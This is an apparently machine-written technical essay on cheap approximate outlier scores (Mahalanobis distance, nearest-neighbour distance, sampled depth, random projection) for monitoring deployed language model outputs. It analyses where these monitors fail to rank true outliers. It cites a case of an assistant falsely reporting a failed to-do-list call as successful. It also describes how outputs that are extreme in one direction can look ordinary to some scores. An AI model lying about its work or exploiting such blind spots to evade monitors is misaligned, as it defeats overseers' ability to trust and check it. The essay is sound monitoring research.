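# Reliability of cheap approximate outlier scores for monitoring the outputs of deployed AI models

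## What outlier scores measure and why monitors approximate them

An outlier score measures how much a data point differs from a collection of ordinary examples, called the reference set. Banks use such scores to find fraudulent payments, and engineers use them to find failing parts. AI safety researchers apply them to the inputs and outputs of language models, hoping to catch behaviour that nobody foresaw. The usual alternative, a classifier trained to tell safe text from unsafe, needs labelled examples of the harm it should catch, and new attacks and kinds of harm keep appearing after training. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) argues for outlier scores because they need only ordinary examples. The drawback is that they measure how unusual a text is rather than how harmful, so a harmless conversation in a rare language may score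 higher than a harmful one in familiar phrasing.

Some of these scores take too long to compute on every output of a deployed model, so monitors use approximate scores that are faster to compute. The exact value usually doesn't matter, because a monitor raises an alarm on the outputs with the highest scores. An approximate score therefore works as well as the exact one if it ranks the outputs in the same order, and above all if it puts the same few at the top.

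### From an output to an alarm

Suppose a user asks an assistant to put "buy groceries" on a to-do list. The assistant's call to the to-do program fails, but it tells the user that the task is on the list. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show why a classifier may need help. If every function call in the classifier's training data succeeded and was labelled "safe", the classifier will probably pass this one too. The failed call is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that the reference data contains no situation like it, and an outlier score might detect that.

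The monitor must first represent the conversation as a vector. A language model already produces suitable vectors when it runs. At every layer, it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The length of this list is the dimension, d, which is commonly 4,096 in models with about 8 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues use the activations from the last hidden layer of a classifier that reads the whole conversation. A monitor can also use an embedding, a single vector that represents the text, but this requires running a separate model.

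Taking activations from the deployed model adds almost no computation, because the model already produces them in normal operation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors at Google DeepMind that use activations this way, and its findings informed a deployment in Gemini. Those monitors are probes, small classifiers trained on labelled attacks, rather than outlier scores, but both obtain activations in the same way and add only the computation needed to process them. Having a second, comparably capable language model read every conversation could double the cost of the service. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that copying out one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay when the model served one request, and 0.067% when it served eight together. These measurements exclude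 the scoring, which accounts for most of the computation an outlier score adds.

The monitor then compares the vector with the reference set to compute the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the developer's system blocks the answer or passes the conversation to a person for review. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed it.

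A slow outlier score either delays users or leaves some of the traffic unscored, depending on where it runs. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs such computations on live traffic in two modes. An inline computation runs while the model is generating and can stop the answer, but it makes the user wait. In vLLM, a serving engine that processes many users' requests in one batch, pausing to score one request holds up the whole batch. An asynchronous computation works from a separate queue. It adds no delay, but it can only report on an answer, not stop it, and when it falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest vectors in the queue.

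### Three scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x lies from the mean μ of the reference set, in units of the data's own spread and correlations:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. If two coordinates have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the first point follows the trend in the data and the second goes against it. The score suits a reference set that forms one roughly elliptical cloud.

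The k-nearest-neighbour score makes no such assumption. It is the distance from x to its k-th closest reference example:

s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

An output close to any cluster of ordinary examples gets a low score, however many clusters there are. In a common variant, the score is the sum or average of the distances to all k neighbours. *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) also lists this variant.

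Halfspace depth does without distances altogether. Pass a flat cut through x (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), note the share of the data on one side, and turn the cut through every direction. The smallest share that turns up is the depth:

HD(x) = min over directions u of P( ⟨u, X⟩ ≤ ⟨u, x⟩ )

where X is a random draw from the reference data and ⟨u, x⟩ is the position of x along the direction u. (Strictly the minimum is an infimum.) A point in the middle of a symmetric cloud has depth one half and a point beyond the edge of the data has depth 0. Low depth marks an outlier, so the outlier score is the depth with its sign reversed.

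### What one score costs

Measuring the distance from a new vector to one reference vector takes one multiplication per coordinate. An exact k-nearest-neighbour score that scans 1,000,000 reference vectors of 4,096 coordinates thus takes about 4.1 billion multiplications, and the monitor has to store some 16 gigabytes of reference vectors at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis distance takes about 17 million multiplications, some 240 times fewer, because it uses only the mean and covariance of the reference set. Nearly all of these multiplications are in the product with the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix Σ⁻¹. *Uniform Convergence Rates for the Approximated Halfspace and Projection Depth* (Nagy, Dyckerhoff and Mozharovskyi, 2019) cites the known result that computing the exact halfspace depth of even a single point is NP-hard when the dimension is arbitrary. Nobody knows a method whose running time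 stays manageable as the dimension grows, so anyone who uses depth on activations uses an approximation.

Whether the 4.1 billion multiplications in a full scan are a lot depends on how often the monitor runs. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so a full scan takes about as much computation as generating half a token. This is negligible if the monitor runs once per conversation. But an example configuration in Khatri's paper reads three layers at every second generated token. A 500-token answer then produces 750 vectors, and the full scans for them take about 3.1 trillion multiplications, compared with 4 trillion for generating the answer. The Mahalanobis distance takes about 13 billion for the same vectors, or 0.3% of the work of generating the answer. It mostly requires work in advance, because all 8.4 million distinct entries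 of a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions have to be estimated from the reference set.

### Why distances become alike

High-dimensional data makes approximation attractive but also risky, because the distances between points become more alike as the number of coordinates grows. This effect is called distance concentration.

If a vector's d coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers, its squared length is a sum of d terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d). The length itself is therefore about √d, with a standard deviation of about √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.7, which does not depend on d. Because the typical length grows with d, this spread falls from 23% of a typical length of 3.1 at d = 10 to 1.1% of a typical length of 64 at d = 4,096. Among 100,000 such points, the farthest from the centre is nearly nine times as far out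 as the nearest in ten dimensions, but only about a tenth farther out in 4,096 dimensions.

For a Gaussian reference set, the Mahalanobis distance rescales and decorrelates the coordinates until they are standard Gaussian, so the scores of ordinary points behave exactly like the lengths in this example. Feng and colleagues report typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100, which matches the square-root rule for vectors of 2,500 to 10,000 coordinates.

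An approximation therefore keeps the order of the points only if its error is small relative to the spread of the scores, not just relative to their size. A 2% error that is the same for every point is harmless, since multiplying all scores by 1.02 leaves their order unchanged, but errors that differ between points can change the order. *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry* (Sao, 2026) gives the exact condition for the worst case. If each of two distances may be off by a fraction ε in either direction, their order is guaranteed to be preserved only if their difference exceeds ε times their sum. Applied to the Gaussian lengths with ε = 0.02, this condition gives the fifth row below. The last row instead assumes that the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 2% of the score.

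| | d = 10 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score | 3.1 | 64 |
| Spread of the scores (standard deviation) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Size of a 2% error | 0.06 | 1.28 |
| Error in units of the spread | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Pairs of points whose order is certain to survive | about 90% | about 1% |
| Pairs in the right order if the errors are random | 97% | 66% |

With the same nominal accuracy, an approximate score orders pairs almost perfectly in ten dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions its ordering is closer to random than to the exact score's. Random guessing would order 50% of the pairs correctly.

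This problem is often less severe for real activations. Sao shows that for a Gaussian cloud the relative spread of the squared distance between two points is √(2/r), where r is an effective dimension, defined as the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues (the variances along its principal directions) divided by the sum of their squares. This dimension equals d when all directions vary equally, but it can be far smaller when a few dominate. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on through 4,096 directions, r is only about 48, and squared distances spread by 20% of their mean instead of 2%. Chen and colleagues find a related structure in language models. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and in some of their models an input activates about 100 of 16,384 features.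 Euclidean distances, and the k-nearest-neighbour scores built on them, benefit when a few directions dominate. The Mahalanobis distance loses this benefit because it divides by the spread in each direction, which gives all 4,096 directions equal weight.

Whether an approximation error can hide an outlier also depends on the kind of outlier. Zimek and colleagues argue that concentration by itself is not the main obstacle, since a point that deviates a little in every coordinate stands out more as dimensions are added. In the Gaussian example, a vector with the value 2 in each of 4,096 coordinates has length 128, some 90 spreads above the typical 64, and a 2% error could not hide it. A vector that is ordinary except for a value of 10 in one coordinate is harder to detect in high dimensions. In ten dimensions its length is about 10.4, more than ten spreads above the typical value. In 4,096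 dimensions its length is 64.8, only one spread above, and many ordinary points lie farther out, so there is no margin for approximation error. The textbook chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* gives the example of an aircraft that passes thousands of airframe tests and fails a handful, where harmless variation in the other tests masks the failures in the total distance.

### How far two orderings agree

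Three measures of agreement between an exact and an approximate score recur in the literature. Kendall's tau looks at all pairs of points. It is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical orderings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Spearman's rho works with ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of point i, and there are n points and no ties, it is

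1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the ranks. Top-k overlap ignores everything except the extreme end: it is the share of the k highest points under one score that are also among the k highest under the other. Two unrelated orderings of n points have an expected overlap of k/n.

For scores that are jointly Gaussian there is a short route from ordinary correlation to rank agreement. Write ρ for the ordinary correlation between the exact and the approximate score. By a formula that Sao credits to Sheppard, the two scores agree on the order of a random pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Tau is twice that probability minus 1, hence

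τ = (2/π) arcsin(ρ)

If the approximation adds independent random error with standard deviation e to a score with spread s, then ρ = 1/√(1 + (e/s)²). In the 2% example, e/s is 0.09 at d = 10, so ρ = 0.996 and τ = 0.94. At d = 4,096, e/s is 1.8, so ρ = 0.48 and τ = 0.32.

Papers tend to report Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, but both can mislead badly when the goal is monitoring. An approximate score could rank 10,000 outputs in the same order as the exact score, except that it puts the ten most extreme outputs at the very bottom. It would be useless for monitoring, yet tau would still be 0.996 and rho 0.994, because the pairs that involve one of those ten make up only 0.2% of all pairs. In *On Evaluation of Outlier Rankings and Outlier Scores*, Schubert, Wojdanowski and colleagues (2012) object to both measures because they treat a confusion between two ordinary points as being as serious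 as one at the top, although the scores of ordinary points hardly vary and their order means little.

Nor does it take a contrived failure. With plain random error the top of the list suffers first, as the same Gaussian model shows when the number of points is large:

| Correlation ρ | Kendall's tau | Overlap of the top 1% | Overlap of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 13% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 54% | 44% |
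| 0.95 | 0.80 | 67% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 85% | 81% |

An approximate score that has a correlation of 0.95 with the exact score, which most fields would consider excellent, still misses four in ten of the outputs that belong in the top 0.1%. Most random pairs of outputs have scores far enough apart that a modest error cannot swap their order, which keeps tau high. The margins that decide which outputs are in the top 0.1% are much smaller. In a Gaussian distribution, the points above that cutoff exceed it by only 0.28 standard deviations on average, while a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an error of 0.33. There are also far more points just below the cutoff than above it, and the error lifts some of them over.

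Top-k overlap gives no credit for near misses. Schubert and colleagues give the example of 100 objects with two true outliers, which a method ranks third and fourth. Its score on the top two is zero, although a reviewer who read four items instead of two would have found both. The figures in the table also assume that the scores follow a single Gaussian distribution. If a few outputs score far above the rest, approximation errors are less likely to push them out of the top k, and the overlap can be much higher. An approximation is most likely to miss outputs near the cutoff, whose exact scores barely separate them from ordinary text.

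## Depth scores computed from random directions

The usual approximation of halfspace depth uses a random sample of directions instead of all of them. It is easy to program and comes very close to the exact depth with enough directions. But a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and no practical number of directions is enough, so the ranking of ordinary outputs depends mostly on which directions were sampled. Better search methods exist, but they require much more computation per output.

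### The projection property

In one dimension, depth takes only sorting and counting: find the share of reference values at or below x and the share at or above it, and take the smaller. The projection property extends this to any dimension. Dyckerhoff, Mozharovskyi and Nagy (2020), in *Approximate computation of projection depths*, define it as follows. Project the point and the data onto a line, compute the one-dimensional depth there, and repeat for every line. The lowest value is the depth of x:

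D(x | X) = inf over directions u of D( ⟨u, x⟩ | ⟨u, X⟩ )

Halfspace depth has this property almost by definition, because every flat cut through x is perpendicular to some direction u, and projecting onto u reduces the cut to a single cut-off point.

Projection outlyingness also looks for the worst direction, but it measures how far out x lies instead of counting points:

O(x) = sup over directions u of ( ⟨u, x⟩ − m(u) ) / s(u)

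Here m(u) is the median of the projected data and s(u) is their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from that median. The projection depth is 1/(1 + O(x)). If the mean and standard deviation replace the median and MAD, the largest value over all directions equals the Mahalanobis distance. The formula Σ⁻¹(x − μ) gives the direction that attains it, so no search is needed. There is no such formula for the median and MAD, and the only exact algorithm for projection depth that Dyckerhoff and colleagues cite is very slow.

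The simplest approximation has four steps:

1. Draw n directions uniformly from the unit sphere. For each, draw d standard Gaussian numbers and divide the vector by its length.
2. Project x and all reference examples onto each direction, which turns each of them into one number per direction.
3. Compute the one-dimensional depth of x in each direction.
4. Take the minimum of the n values.

Sampling random directions can overestimate a point's depth but never underestimate it, because the exact depth is the minimum over all directions. For the point (3, 0) in a standard two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the best direction runs from the center to the point and gives a depth of 0.0013. A direction 30 degrees off gives 0.0047, and one 60 degrees off gives 0.067, so missing the best direction makes an outlier look more central than it is. The ranking can also change, because depths don't all rise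 in the same proportion when the distance between the best direction and the nearest sampled one varies by chance from point to point.

With fixed directions, the monitor does most of the computation in advance by projecting the reference set once and storing the results. Scoring each new vector then takes n × d multiplications, or about 410 million for 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. That is 24 times as many as computing a Mahalanobis distance and a tenth as many as scanning a million reference vectors.

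### How many directions are enough

Nagy and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian and other sufficiently regular distributions, the approximation's largest error over all points shrinks to zero as the number of directions grows. How fast it shrinks depends on the largest gap that the sampled directions leave on the sphere. With n directions in d dimensions, this gap covers about (log n + d log log n)/n of the sphere's surface, which is 0.06% for 100,000 directions in 20 dimensions. A cap of that size still has a radius of 49 degrees, so some points have no sampled direction within 49 degrees of their best one.

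For a standard Gaussian distribution, the deviation of a point x along a direction at angle θ from the best one is ‖x‖ cos θ instead of ‖x‖. Nagy and colleagues used this to calculate the largest error in depth, on a scale where depth never exceeds 0.5. For comparison, the last row below gives the exact depth of a Gaussian point of typical length.

| Directions | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
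| 100 | 0.135 | 0.270 | 0.409 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.143 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.100 |
| Exact depth of a typical point | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |

Using 100,000 directions instead of 1,000 cuts the error to about a ninth in five dimensions, but only halves it in 20. The error bounds are somewhat lower for distributions with heavy tails (0.066 instead of 0.100 for the Cauchy distribution in the last case), because their depth changes more slowly with direction. Nagy and colleagues conclude that in more than five dimensions the method is not precise enough for practical use with a reasonable number of directions, and they recommend more elaborate algorithms.

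Two more of their results matter for real activations. First, stretching or rotating the coordinate system does not change the exact depth, but it does change the approximation, because directions that are uniform in one system are not uniform in another. Their bound on the largest gap grows roughly with the square of the ratio between the most and the least stretched directions, and in activations that ratio can be large. Second, the largest error never shrinks to zero for a finite reference set. A point just outside the outermost reference examples has depth 0, but a sampled direction gives it that depth only if the direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the nearest face of the cloud. Any other direction leaves at least one reference example beyond the point. With 10,000 examples, the approximate depth is then at least 0.0001. This error is small, but depths of this size distinguish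 one outlier from another.

*A Trainable Centrality Framework for Modern Data* (2025) uses random directions to compute both halfspace and projection depth. It doubles the number of directions with each added dimension, which Dyckerhoff and colleagues consider a reasonable requirement for constant accuracy, but caps the number at 50,000. With 1,000 reference examples, the doubling rule reaches that cap at d = 7, and accuracy falls with each further dimension.

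### Where the errors occur

The largest error over all points overstates the error on actual data if no data lie where the error is large. In the 20-dimensional Gaussian case, the error of 0.100 occurs at a distance of about 1.2 from the centre, where the approximation gives a depth of 0.21 instead of 0.11. Typical points are at a distance of 4.4, and fewer than one in 100 million lies as close to the centre as 1.2. At the typical distance, the approximate depth is about 0.0002, which is roughly forty times the exact value, but both are close to zero.

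Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira (2023), in *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth*, asked for which points the method works. (Tukey's depth is another name for halfspace depth.) They assume data from a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a convex body, scaled so that every direction has variance 1. The answer depends on the depth of the point:

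- Near depth 0, a number of directions that does not grow with the dimension is enough for most points.
- Near the maximum of 1/2, slightly more than d directions are enough. If the distribution has a centre of symmetry, on the order of d log d directions also suffice to locate it approximately.
- In between, the number must grow exponentially with d. With fewer directions the approximate depth of all such points drifts towards 1/2.

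The third result occurs because nearly all directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular to any given one. For example, a point at distance 1.2 from the centre of a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian cloud typically deviates by 0.08 along the best of 100,000 random directions, which gives a depth of 0.47 instead of 0.11.

In high dimensions nearly all points have low depth, not only outliers, so a monitor gains little from the fact that low depth is easy to approximate. Briend and colleagues show that the share of points with a depth above any fixed ε falls exponentially with the dimension d. In 4,096 dimensions, the exact depth of a typical Gaussian point is below 10⁻⁸⁹⁰. With a reference set of any realistic size, the exact score is therefore 0 for practically every new output, ordinary or not, and cannot be used to rank them.

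The proof also shows why so few directions are enough near depth 0. In any one random direction, an ordinary point has a 1% chance of landing among the lowest 1% of the data. Different random directions are almost perpendicular, so their results are almost independent, and the chance that none of k directions puts the point in the lowest 1% is roughly 0.99ᵏ. After 1,000 directions it is 0.004%. An ordinary point therefore gets a low approximate depth by luck. This value is accurate, because the exact depth is also near zero, but it is very little help in deciding which of two points lies farther out, since a guarantee that the depth is correct to within 0.01 is useless for ranking points whose depths are all below 0.01.

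The guarantee also does not cover every shallow point. Briend and colleagues consider data spread uniformly over a cube whose coordinates run from −1.73 to 1.73, and a point at the centre of one face. The point's exact depth is 0, because no data lie beyond that face, but with high probability its approximate depth is at least 1/4 unless the number of directions is exponential in d. The effect is stronger in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the activations. If the point is moved to 5 on the first coordinate, well outside the cube, and the other 4,095 coordinates are zero, its approximate depth with 100,000 directions is typically about 0.37. Ordinary points from inside the cube get about 0.00001, so the point outside the data ranks as the most central. An output whose activations are extreme in one respect and average in all others would resemble this point.

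### What happens to the order

Projection outlyingness makes the effect on rankings easy to calculate. If the data are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, every projection has median 0 and the same MAD, s. The exact outlyingness is therefore ‖x‖/s. The approximation is

Oₙ(x) = ‖x‖ × (largest cosine between x and any sampled direction) / s

The exact score includes only the first factor, the length. The second factor, the largest cosine, measures how closely the best-aligned sampled direction matches that of x. For Gaussian data the two factors are independent, because length and direction are independent. The approximate score ranks points in the same order as the exact score if the lengths vary much more between points than the largest cosines do.

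Because of distance concentration, the lengths vary by only 5.8% of their typical value at d = 150 and by 1.1% at d = 4,096. The cosine between x and a random direction, multiplied by √d, approximately follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The largest of 100,000 draws from that distribution averages 4.38, with a standard deviation of 0.27, or 6.2% of the average. At d = 4,096 the largest cosine is thus about 4.38/64 = 0.068, so the closest of 100,000 directions is 86 degrees away from x. At d = 150 the Gaussian approximation slightly overestimates the largest cosine, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The exact distribution gives an average of 0.348, with a standard deviation of 5.8% of that average.

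Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two independent terms. Let a be the relative spread of the lengths and b that of the largest cosines. The correlation between the exact and the approximate score is then

ρ ≈ a / √(a² + b²)

At d = 150 the two spreads are equal, so the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. At d = 4,096 the correlation is 0.011/√(0.011² + 0.062²), or about 0.18.

| 100,000 random directions, Gaussian data | d = 150 | d = 4,096 |
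|---|---|---|
| Relative spread of the lengths | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Average largest cosine | 0.348 | 0.068 |
| Relative spread of the largest cosine | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Correlation with the exact score | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Kendall's tau | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| Overlap of the top 1% | about 18% | about 2% |

An unrelated ranking would have an overlap of 1% in the last row. The overlap is lower than it would be for a Gaussian error with the same correlation, because the largest cosine has a long upper tail. Points that happen to lie close to a sampled direction therefore take most of the top places. Using a billion directions, 10,000 times as many, would raise the correlation at d = 4,096 only from 0.18 to about 0.3.

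The error is multiplicative, so it grows with the point's distance. Nagy and colleagues therefore find that outlyingness, unlike depth, cannot be approximated uniformly. For any number of directions, the error exceeds any given limit at points far enough out. The corresponding depth, 1/(1 + O), can be approximated uniformly only because it is close to 0 for all distant points. The growing error matters less for ranking than it may seem, since a factor that varies by a few percent cannot hide a point twice as far out as the rest. With 100,000 directions at d = 4,096, an output needs a length of about 83 to have an even chance of ranking in the top 0.1%, compared with 66 under the exact score. These lengths are 27 and 3 standard deviations, respectively, above the typical length of 64, based on the spread of ordinary lengths. The vector of length 128 in the previous section's example would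 still stand out.

Experiments with curves show that random directions can find outliers of this blatant kind. Bočinec, Nagy and Yeon (2026), in *Projection depth for functional data*, simulated samples of 500 curves, 50 of them outliers, and ranked them by a projection depth that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary. They used 10,000 random directions for curves recorded at 101 points. With the weakest setting of that filter, the 50 curves with the lowest depths were nearly all outliers in each of six tests. In one test the outliers were rapid oscillations that stayed within the range of the ordinary curves, and a common alternative, modified band depth, ranked them no better than chance. The approximation also converged faster for a peripheral curve than for a central one. Bočinec and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a direction in which an outlier looks extreme,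 and they connect the slow convergence at the centre with the results of Briend and colleagues. However, neighbouring points on these curves are strongly correlated, so the data vary mainly in a few directions, and the calculation above for 4,096 equal directions does not apply to them. Activations probably lie between the two cases.

### Searching instead of sampling

Most randomly sampled directions are far from the best one. Refined random search, one of eight methods that Dyckerhoff and colleagues describe, therefore searches around the best direction found so far. It starts from an arbitrary direction and draws candidates from the hemisphere around it. Whenever a candidate gives a lower depth, it becomes the new centre. After a fixed number of candidates, the neighbourhood shrinks by a constant factor, and the search continues for a set number of rounds. The method draws the angle between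 candidate and centre uniformly, because sampling uniformly from the neighbourhood itself would put nearly all candidates near its edge. In ten dimensions, 99.8% of a small neighbourhood's surface lies more than halfway from its centre to its edge.

Small steps avoid the exponential cost. Suppose the current direction is at angle θ from the best one, and the search takes a step of angle φ in a random sideways direction. For Gaussian data the step is an improvement if

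t × tan θ > tan(φ/2)

where t is the cosine between the step and the way to the best direction, a random number with standard deviation of about 1/√d. At d = 150, plain sampling with 100,000 directions ends about 70 degrees from the target. From there a step of 90 degrees succeeds about three times in a million, a step of 45 degrees 3% of the time, and a step of 6 degrees about 41% of the time. Near the target the steps must shrink further. At 10 degrees from it, a 6-degree step almost always fails, but a step of 0.6 degrees succeeds about 36% of the time.

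The search can get stuck in a direction that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Dyckerhoff and colleagues plotted the depth over all directions for several three-dimensional distributions and found little sign of this problem, but that is weak evidence about data with thousands of dimensions. They also tried starting a different method, simulated annealing, from the direction that leads from the mean of the data to x. For the standard Gaussian data above, this direction is already the best one.

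Leone, Mozharovskyi and Bounie (2025), in *Massive parallelization of projection-based depths*, ran refined random search on graphics processors, up to 7,000 times faster than before. They report better precision and shorter running times on simulated data. The closer the search comes to the best direction, the better it preserves the order of the exact scores. If it ended within 10 degrees of the best direction for every point, the formula for ρ above would give a correlation of at least 0.99 with the exact score for Gaussian data at d = 150. At d = 4,096, where the lengths vary less, the same accuracy would guarantee a correlation of only about 0.82.

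For Gaussian data, however, a monitor doesn't need to search through directions, because the plain Mahalanobis distance ranks points in the same order as the exact projection outlyingness. Projection depth is meant for less regular data. A few extreme reference examples can distort the mean and covariance matrix but barely change the median and MAD. A Mahalanobis distance with robust estimates of the mean and covariance also limits the influence of such examples, without searching through directions for every output.

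Refined search also loses the advantage of fixed directions. The search follows different directions for each output, so the monitor has to project the whole reference set onto new directions each time. With 100,000 directions, 10,000 reference examples and 4,096 dimensions, this takes about 4.1 trillion multiplications for a single vector, about as many as generating the 500-token answer in the previous section's example. Graphics processors make the search faster, but the monitor would then compete with the deployed model for the same hardware.

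Castellanos and Mozharovskyi (2025), in *Data Depth as a Risk*, replace the random search with training. Finding the flat cut through x that leaves the fewest reference examples on one side is like training a linear classifier to make the fewest errors. They show that halfspace depth is the minimum loss over a set of classifiers under a particular labelling of the points. Standard machine learning algorithms can then search for this minimum, and other sets of simple classifiers give new kinds of depth. They report good results in anomaly detection, but each new point requires a separate round of training.

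### Averaging over directions: depth scores for text

The best-known use of sampled depth on text is in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022). Colombo, Gomes and colleagues use integrated rank-weighted depth instead of halfspace depth, partly because halfspace depth converges slowly. Their score also takes the one-dimensional depth of x in each random direction, but it averages the values instead of taking the minimum, so there is no need to search for the worst direction.

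An average over random directions is much easier to approximate than a minimum. Its random error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of directions, whatever the dimension. For standard Gaussian data, the exact average is 1/2 − arctan(‖x‖/√d)/π, which decreases steadily as the length of x increases and so gives the same order as the exact outlyingness. At d = 4,096, the ordinary variation in length changes this average by about 0.0018. With 1,000 directions, the random error is 0.0046 and the correlation with the exact score is about 0.36. With 100,000 directions, the error is 0.0005 and the correlation is about 0.97. The minimum over 100,000 directions reached a correlation of 0.18.

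The disadvantage is that averaging nearly erases a deviation in a single direction. The point outside the cube would again rank as highly central, and this time using more directions would not help, because even the exact average ranks it that way. For standard Gaussian data, the average also depends only on the length of the vector, which takes just 4,096 multiplications to compute.

Colombo and colleagues tested the score on text classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, language models much smaller than today's assistants. The classifiers sorted film reviews by sentiment, for example, or questions by type, and the detector had to flag texts from other datasets. It averaged a text's activations over all layers and compared the result with those for training texts of the same predicted class. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution text gets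 a higher outlier score than a random ordinary one. Over 1,440 configurations, the detector averaged 97.0%, against 93.8% for the usual method at the time, the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the out-of-distribution texts, the detector wrongly flagged 15.4% of ordinary texts, against 19.8% for the Mahalanobis distance.

Much of this advantage comes from how the layers are combined. On the last layer alone, the Mahalanobis distance did better than the depth score, with an AUROC of 93.8% against 92.6% and a false positive rate of 19.8% against 37.8%. On the layer averages, its AUROC dropped to 81.2%, which Colombo and colleagues attribute to its assumption that the data are Gaussian. The ranking of the methods also varied with the training data. For classifiers trained on TREC, a collection of questions, the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer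 reached 99.0% and the depth score 97.6%. These tests all measured how well the scores detect text from a different dataset, which is often obvious from its topic or style, and none measured how well they detect unsafe answers from an assistant.

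## Distances and angles measured after random projection

The previous section's method draws random directions to find the one in which a point looks most extreme. Random projection instead records a vector's coordinate along each of m random directions, treats these m numbers as a shorter vector, and measures distances between the shorter vectors. With m = 256, scanning a million reference vectors takes 256 million multiplications instead of 4.1 billion, and the reference set shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 1. Projecting the new vector adds about a million multiplications.

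Random projection keeps distances close to their original values but can still change their order. If the data vary equally in 4,096 directions, the order of the distances after projection to 256 dimensions matches the original only slightly better than a random order would. Projection preserves the order much better if a few directions account for most of the variation. An outlier far from all other points can still be detected in either case.

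### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

A random projection multiplies every vector by the same matrix A, which has m rows and d columns. In the Gaussian version, the entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. If v is the difference between two vectors, each coordinate of Av has variance ‖v‖²/m, so the squared length of Av equals ‖v‖² on average. Its relative standard deviation is √(2/m), or 8.8% for m = 256. This error does not depend on d, which makes the method useful for very long vectors.

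The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 extends this from one distance to all distances among n points. Let D be the squared distance between two points before the projection and D′ the squared distance after it. If m is at least a constant times log(n)/ε², then with high probability every pair satisfies

(1 − ε) D ≤ D′ ≤ (1 + ε) D

The textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that m needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of pairs to keep the errors small for all pairs at once, because the chance of a large error in any one distance falls exponentially with m. Matrices with entries of ±1/√m also work, as do sparse matrices, which are faster to apply because most of their entries are zero.

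A monitor that compares one output with a million reference examples needs a million distances. By a standard bound that Sao uses, the projection must have m ≥ 153/ε² dimensions for 99% certainty that all these distances are within the tolerance ε. This gives 612 dimensions for ε = 0.5, 3,823 for ε = 0.2 and 15,291 for ε = 0.1. The bound is about twice as high as necessary, but even half of 15,291 is more than the original 4,096 dimensions.

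### Why preserved distances can change order

By Sao's condition from the first section, the lemma's bound guarantees the order of two squared distances only if their difference exceeds ε times their sum. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud (one that varies equally in all directions) with d = 4,096, the difference between the squared distances from one output to two reference examples, divided by their sum, has a standard deviation of only 1.4%. A bound with ε = 0.2 therefore guarantees the order of practically no pair. A bound with ε = 0.01 would guarantee the order of 46% of pairs, but the formula above requires 1.5 million dimensions for it.

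Sao shows that the lemma's bound alone gives no reason to expect random projection to preserve the order of distances, though the order might survive because most errors are smaller than the bound allows. Suppose each point from an isotropic Gaussian cloud in d dimensions is replaced with a fresh random vector in m dimensions, scaled to keep the typical distance the same. The new vectors contain no information about the old ones. Yet if d is at least m, and m is of the size the lemma prescribes, the new distances satisfy the bound with high probability. The distances within each cloud are nearly all alike, and both clouds have the same typical distance, so each new distance is close to the one it replaces.

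In a simulation with 100 points, d = 8,192, m = 1,024 and ε = 0.2, a random projection satisfied the bound in all 30 trials and the random replacement in 28. The difference showed only in the variation around the typical distance. At m = 2,048, the correlation with the original squared distances was 0.55 for the projected distances and 0.01 for the replacements. A developer who checks only that no distance changed by more than 20% might therefore accept random numbers in place of a projection.

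### How much of the order survives

Sao also calculates how often a genuine projection keeps two distances in order. Let x₀ be an output and x₁ and x₂ two reference examples. The difference between their squared distances from x₀ is an inner product:

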